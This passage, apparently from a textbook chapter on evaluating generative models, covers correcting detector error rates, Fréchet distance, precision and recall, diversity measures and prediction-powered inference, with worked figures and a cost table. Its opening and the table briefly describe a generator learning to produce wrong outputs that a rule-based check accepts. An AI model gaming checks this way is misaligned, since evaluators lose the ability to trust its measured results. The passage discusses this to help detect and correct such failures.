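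Suppose the generator then learns to produce incorrect pictures that the detector accepts, so that $f$ rises to 0.6, and only 60% of its pictures are correct. The reported rate becomes 78%. Correcting it with the old error rates gives $0.73/0.85 = 86\%$, which is even further from the true 60%. The evaluator has to measure the error rates again on the new generator's outputs.

The same precautions apply as for reward models. Developers can keep some unit tests out of training and use a second detector of a different kind for evaluation. Inspecting a random sample of the outputs that passed also helps. If none of 50 sampled passes is false, the share of false passes is probably below 6% (the upper end of a 95% interval). Running a rule usually takes little compute. Most of the effort goes into writing good tests and finding cases that they miss.

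### Measures on sets of outputs

Set-level measures can detect a loss of diversity that scores for single outputs miss. They compare many outputs with one another or with a reference set, such as real photographs. For images, a network trained for another purpose first turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features.

The Fréchet distance is the best-known measure for images. It summarises the features of each set by their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and compares the two summaries:

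$$d^2 = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

With only one feature, the squared distance reduces to $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$. Suppose the reference set has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A generator with the right mean but a standard deviation of only 0.2 has nearly collapsed, and its squared distance is $0.8^2 = 0.64$. A generator with the right standard deviation but a mean of 0.8 also gets 0.64, so the distance alone can't show which problem a generator has.

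The Fréchet distance also treats the reference set as ideal. If developers tune a generator to make pictures that people like better than ordinary photographs, the distance may get worse because the pictures differ more from the reference set. Small samples also inflate the distance. Two samples from the same distribution have slightly different means and covariances by chance, and these differences add up over thousands of features. Evaluators should therefore use the same number of pictures for every generator, preferably many thousands.

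Precision and recall measure the two problems in the example separately. Unrealistic pictures lower precision, and missing kinds of picture lower recall. To calculate precision, software draws a ball around each reference picture in feature space, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall inside at least one ball. Recall is the same calculation with the two sets swapped, so it gives the share of reference pictures that fall inside at least one ball around a generated picture.

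Recall measures whether each kind of picture appears, but not how often. In the earlier example, training left a generator drawing sunset portraits 96% of the time and four other kinds of dog picture 1% of the time each. A sample of 100 might contain one picture of a dog on a beach. Its nearest neighbours would be pictures of other kinds, far away in feature space, so its ball would be large and probably cover all the beach pictures in the reference set. Both precision and recall could stay near 100% despite the collapse.

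A direct measure of diversity works better here. If $p_i$ is the share of pictures of kind $i$, the effective number of kinds is $1/\sum_i p_i^2$. It falls from 5 before training to 1.08 after. Real outputs don't come sorted into kinds, so evaluators usually average the feature distance between every pair of samples for the same prompt. The main weakness of this measure is that it counts defects as variety, so a broken generator that returns random noise, or a different distortion each time, can look very diverse.

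Comparing outputs for the same prompt is important. Suppose a generator always returns the same picture for a given prompt, but its pictures for 10,000 different prompts together resemble the reference set. With one picture per prompt, its Fréchet distance and recall would both be good. Several samples per prompt would reveal the repetition. The samples drawn to reduce noise in the held-out score can be reused for this, so it takes little extra work.

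### Correcting many scores with a few labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines many automatic scores with a small number of human labels. The evaluator uses the labels to measure the scorer's average error, then subtracts that error from the scorer's overall result. MINTADJUST, the translation correction described earlier, used other metrics in place of human labels, so it could not remove errors that the metrics shared.

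Suppose a held-out reward model prefers a trained generator to its baseline in 70% of 10,000 comparisons. People and the reward model also judge another 300 comparisons, drawn at random from the same population:

| | Scorer prefers trained | Scorer prefers baseline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer trained | 162 | 24 | 186 |
| People prefer baseline | 51 | 63 | 114 |
| Total | 213 | 87 | 300 |

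On these 300 comparisons, the trained generator's win rate is 71% according to the scorer and 62% according to people. The scorer is 9 points too high, so the corrected estimate is $70 - 9 = 61\%$. As long as the 300 comparisons are a random sample, the estimate is unbiased relative to the human labels, however bad the scorer is.

But is it more precise than simply using the 300 labels? Let $Y$ be 1 if people prefer the trained generator and 0 otherwise, and let $F$ be the scorer's verdict in the same form. With $n$ labelled and $N$ unlabelled comparisons, Dorner and colleagues give the variance of the plain correction as

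$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-F)}{n}.$$

The difference $Y-F$ is 1 in 8% of the labelled comparisons, −1 in 17% and 0 in the 75% where people and the scorer agree. Its mean is −0.09, so its variance is $0.25 - 0.09^2 = 0.242$. The variance of $Y$ is $0.62 \times 0.38 = 0.236$. The plain correction therefore has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the labels alone. Scoring 10,000 extra comparisons has made the estimate slightly less precise, because the correction adds noise from the scorer's disagreements with people.

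Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by using only part of the scorer's information. Their estimate of the win rate is

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y_n + \lambda\,(\bar F_N - \bar F_n),$$

where the bars are averages over the labelled or unlabelled comparisons. With $\lambda = 0$ this is the human win rate, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is the plain correction. The variance is

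$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,F) + \lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(F)}{n} + \frac{\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(F)}{N}.$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives the best value:

$$\lambda^{*} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,F)}{(1 + n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(F)}.$$

People and the scorer both prefer the trained generator in 54% of the labelled comparisons, so the covariance is $0.54 - 0.62 \times 0.71 = 0.0998$. The variance of $F$ is $0.71 \times 0.29 = 0.206$, and $\lambda^{*}$ is 0.47. The scorer's win rate is 1 point lower on the large set than on the labelled one, which suggests that the labelled comparisons slightly favoured the trained generator by chance. The tuned estimate is 61.5%, about half a point below the human result.

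Substituting $\lambda^{*}$ into the variance gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{\rho^2}{1+n/N}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $Y$ and $F$. (It is not the error correlation for which earlier sections used the same letter.) Here $\rho^2 = 0.0998^2/(0.236 \times 0.206) = 0.205$. With an unlimited number of scored comparisons, the 300 labels are as informative as $300/(1-0.205) \approx 377$ labels would be alone. With 10,000 it is about 375, and the standard error is 2.5 points.

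The saving is therefore about 75 votes, or about $37 at 50 cents each. Using an LLM judge to score the 10,000 comparisons would cost $40 at 0.4 cents a verdict, which would cancel the saving, or $4 at 0.04 cents. Generating the outputs also costs money, unless the evaluator already has them.

Sorting the outputs before anyone labels them gives nearly the same benefit. The evaluator can draw 210 of her 300 comparisons at random from those where the scorer rates the trained generator higher and 90 from the rest, matching the scorer's 70–30 split, and then average the human verdicts. This keeps the labelled sample from favouring either generator by chance. For a scorer with only two possible verdicts, the variance is almost exactly that of the tuned correction. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends that evaluators first use the automatic scores to organise a simple human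 sample, and add a further correction only if it improves the result enough to justify its full cost.

### The limit on savings

More automatic scores can't make up for weak agreement with people. If each generator wins half the comparisons and the scorer's errors are balanced, a scorer with accuracy $a$ has $\rho = 2a - 1$. Each label is then worth at most $1/(4a(1-a))$ labels:

| Agreement with people | What 300 labels are worth |
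|---|---|
| 68% | 345 |
| 75% | 400 |
| 85% | 588 |
| 90% | 833 |
| 95% | 1,579 |

(The example gave 377 instead of 400 mainly because its win rate was 62% instead of 50%.) *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched 68.34% of the human preferences in its data, which shows which part of the table applies to chatbot comparisons. The paper's method aims to improve on this by training a classifier to predict which comparisons the judge and people will agree on, then using those predictions to select judge labels.

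Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better than the tuned correction if the judge's verdicts and the true verdicts are both yes-or-no and the labelled outputs are a random sample. They also prove that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with the true verdicts no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. In that case, using the judge improves the estimate by at most as much as doubling the number of labels would.

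A judge's agreement with the labels doesn't by itself determine how many labels it saves. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge grades 90% of the model's answers correctly, so the judge makes as many mistakes as the model. If all the judge's mistakes are on correct answers, half of the answers it marks as wrong really are wrong, and 300 labels combined with the judge's grades are as informative as 540 labels alone. If all its mistakes are on wrong answers, it marks every answer as correct and adds no information.

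In experiments by Dorner and colleagues, savings stayed below a factor of two on MT-Bench, where GPT-4's verdicts served as the cheap scores. On MMLU, savings from yes-or-no judging exceeded that limit only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. An evaluator with a reward model can do the same by letting $F$ be the predicted probability of a win, based on the gap between the two scores, which keeps information that a simple win or loss discards.

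The factor-of-two limit does not apply when judging an output is much easier than producing it. It also does not formally cover the example of a 62% win rate with 75% agreement, because the agreement is higher than the win rate, but the saving in that example was only about a quarter.

Evaluators have to repeat the labelling for each new generator, because the scorer's bias can change with the outputs. They should also avoid relying on very few labels. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which introduces a software library for these methods, notes that the usual confidence intervals become less accurate when the labelled set is small and points to resampling as an alternative. If several labelled outputs share a prompt, the intervals also need clustered standard errors.

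Most PPI methods assume that earlier votes don't affect which models are compared next, but some websites use those votes to choose the next comparison. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends PPI to rankings built from votes collected this way.

### Comparison of methods

Prices for human votes assume 50 cents each, and those for LLM judges come from the fast models tested in 2026.

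| Method | What it adds to a reward model's score | How it fails | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparison | The judgement of the people who matter | Results vary with the panel, and small differences need many votes | 780 votes, or $390, to detect a 55% win rate |
| LLM judge | Written criteria and correct answers to compare against | Favours similar models and those trained on its own outputs | 0.04 to 0.4 cents per verdict |
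| Check by rule | A definite verdict on one property | Covers nothing else, and a generator can learn to pass falsely | Labour to write the tests, then very little |
| Fréchet distance | Similarity between a set of outputs and a reference set | Can't separate a shift from a collapse, and penalises departures from the reference | Thousands of outputs and a reference set |
| Precision and recall | Separate measures of realism and coverage | Can miss changes in how often each kind of output appears | Thousands of outputs and a reference set |
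| Diversity within prompts | A direct test for collapse | Counts noise and defects as variety | Several samples per prompt |
| Prediction-powered inference | An estimate free of the scorer's average bias relative to people | Saves few labels when the scorer agrees weakly with people | 300 labels, or $150, for each generator, plus the automatic scores |
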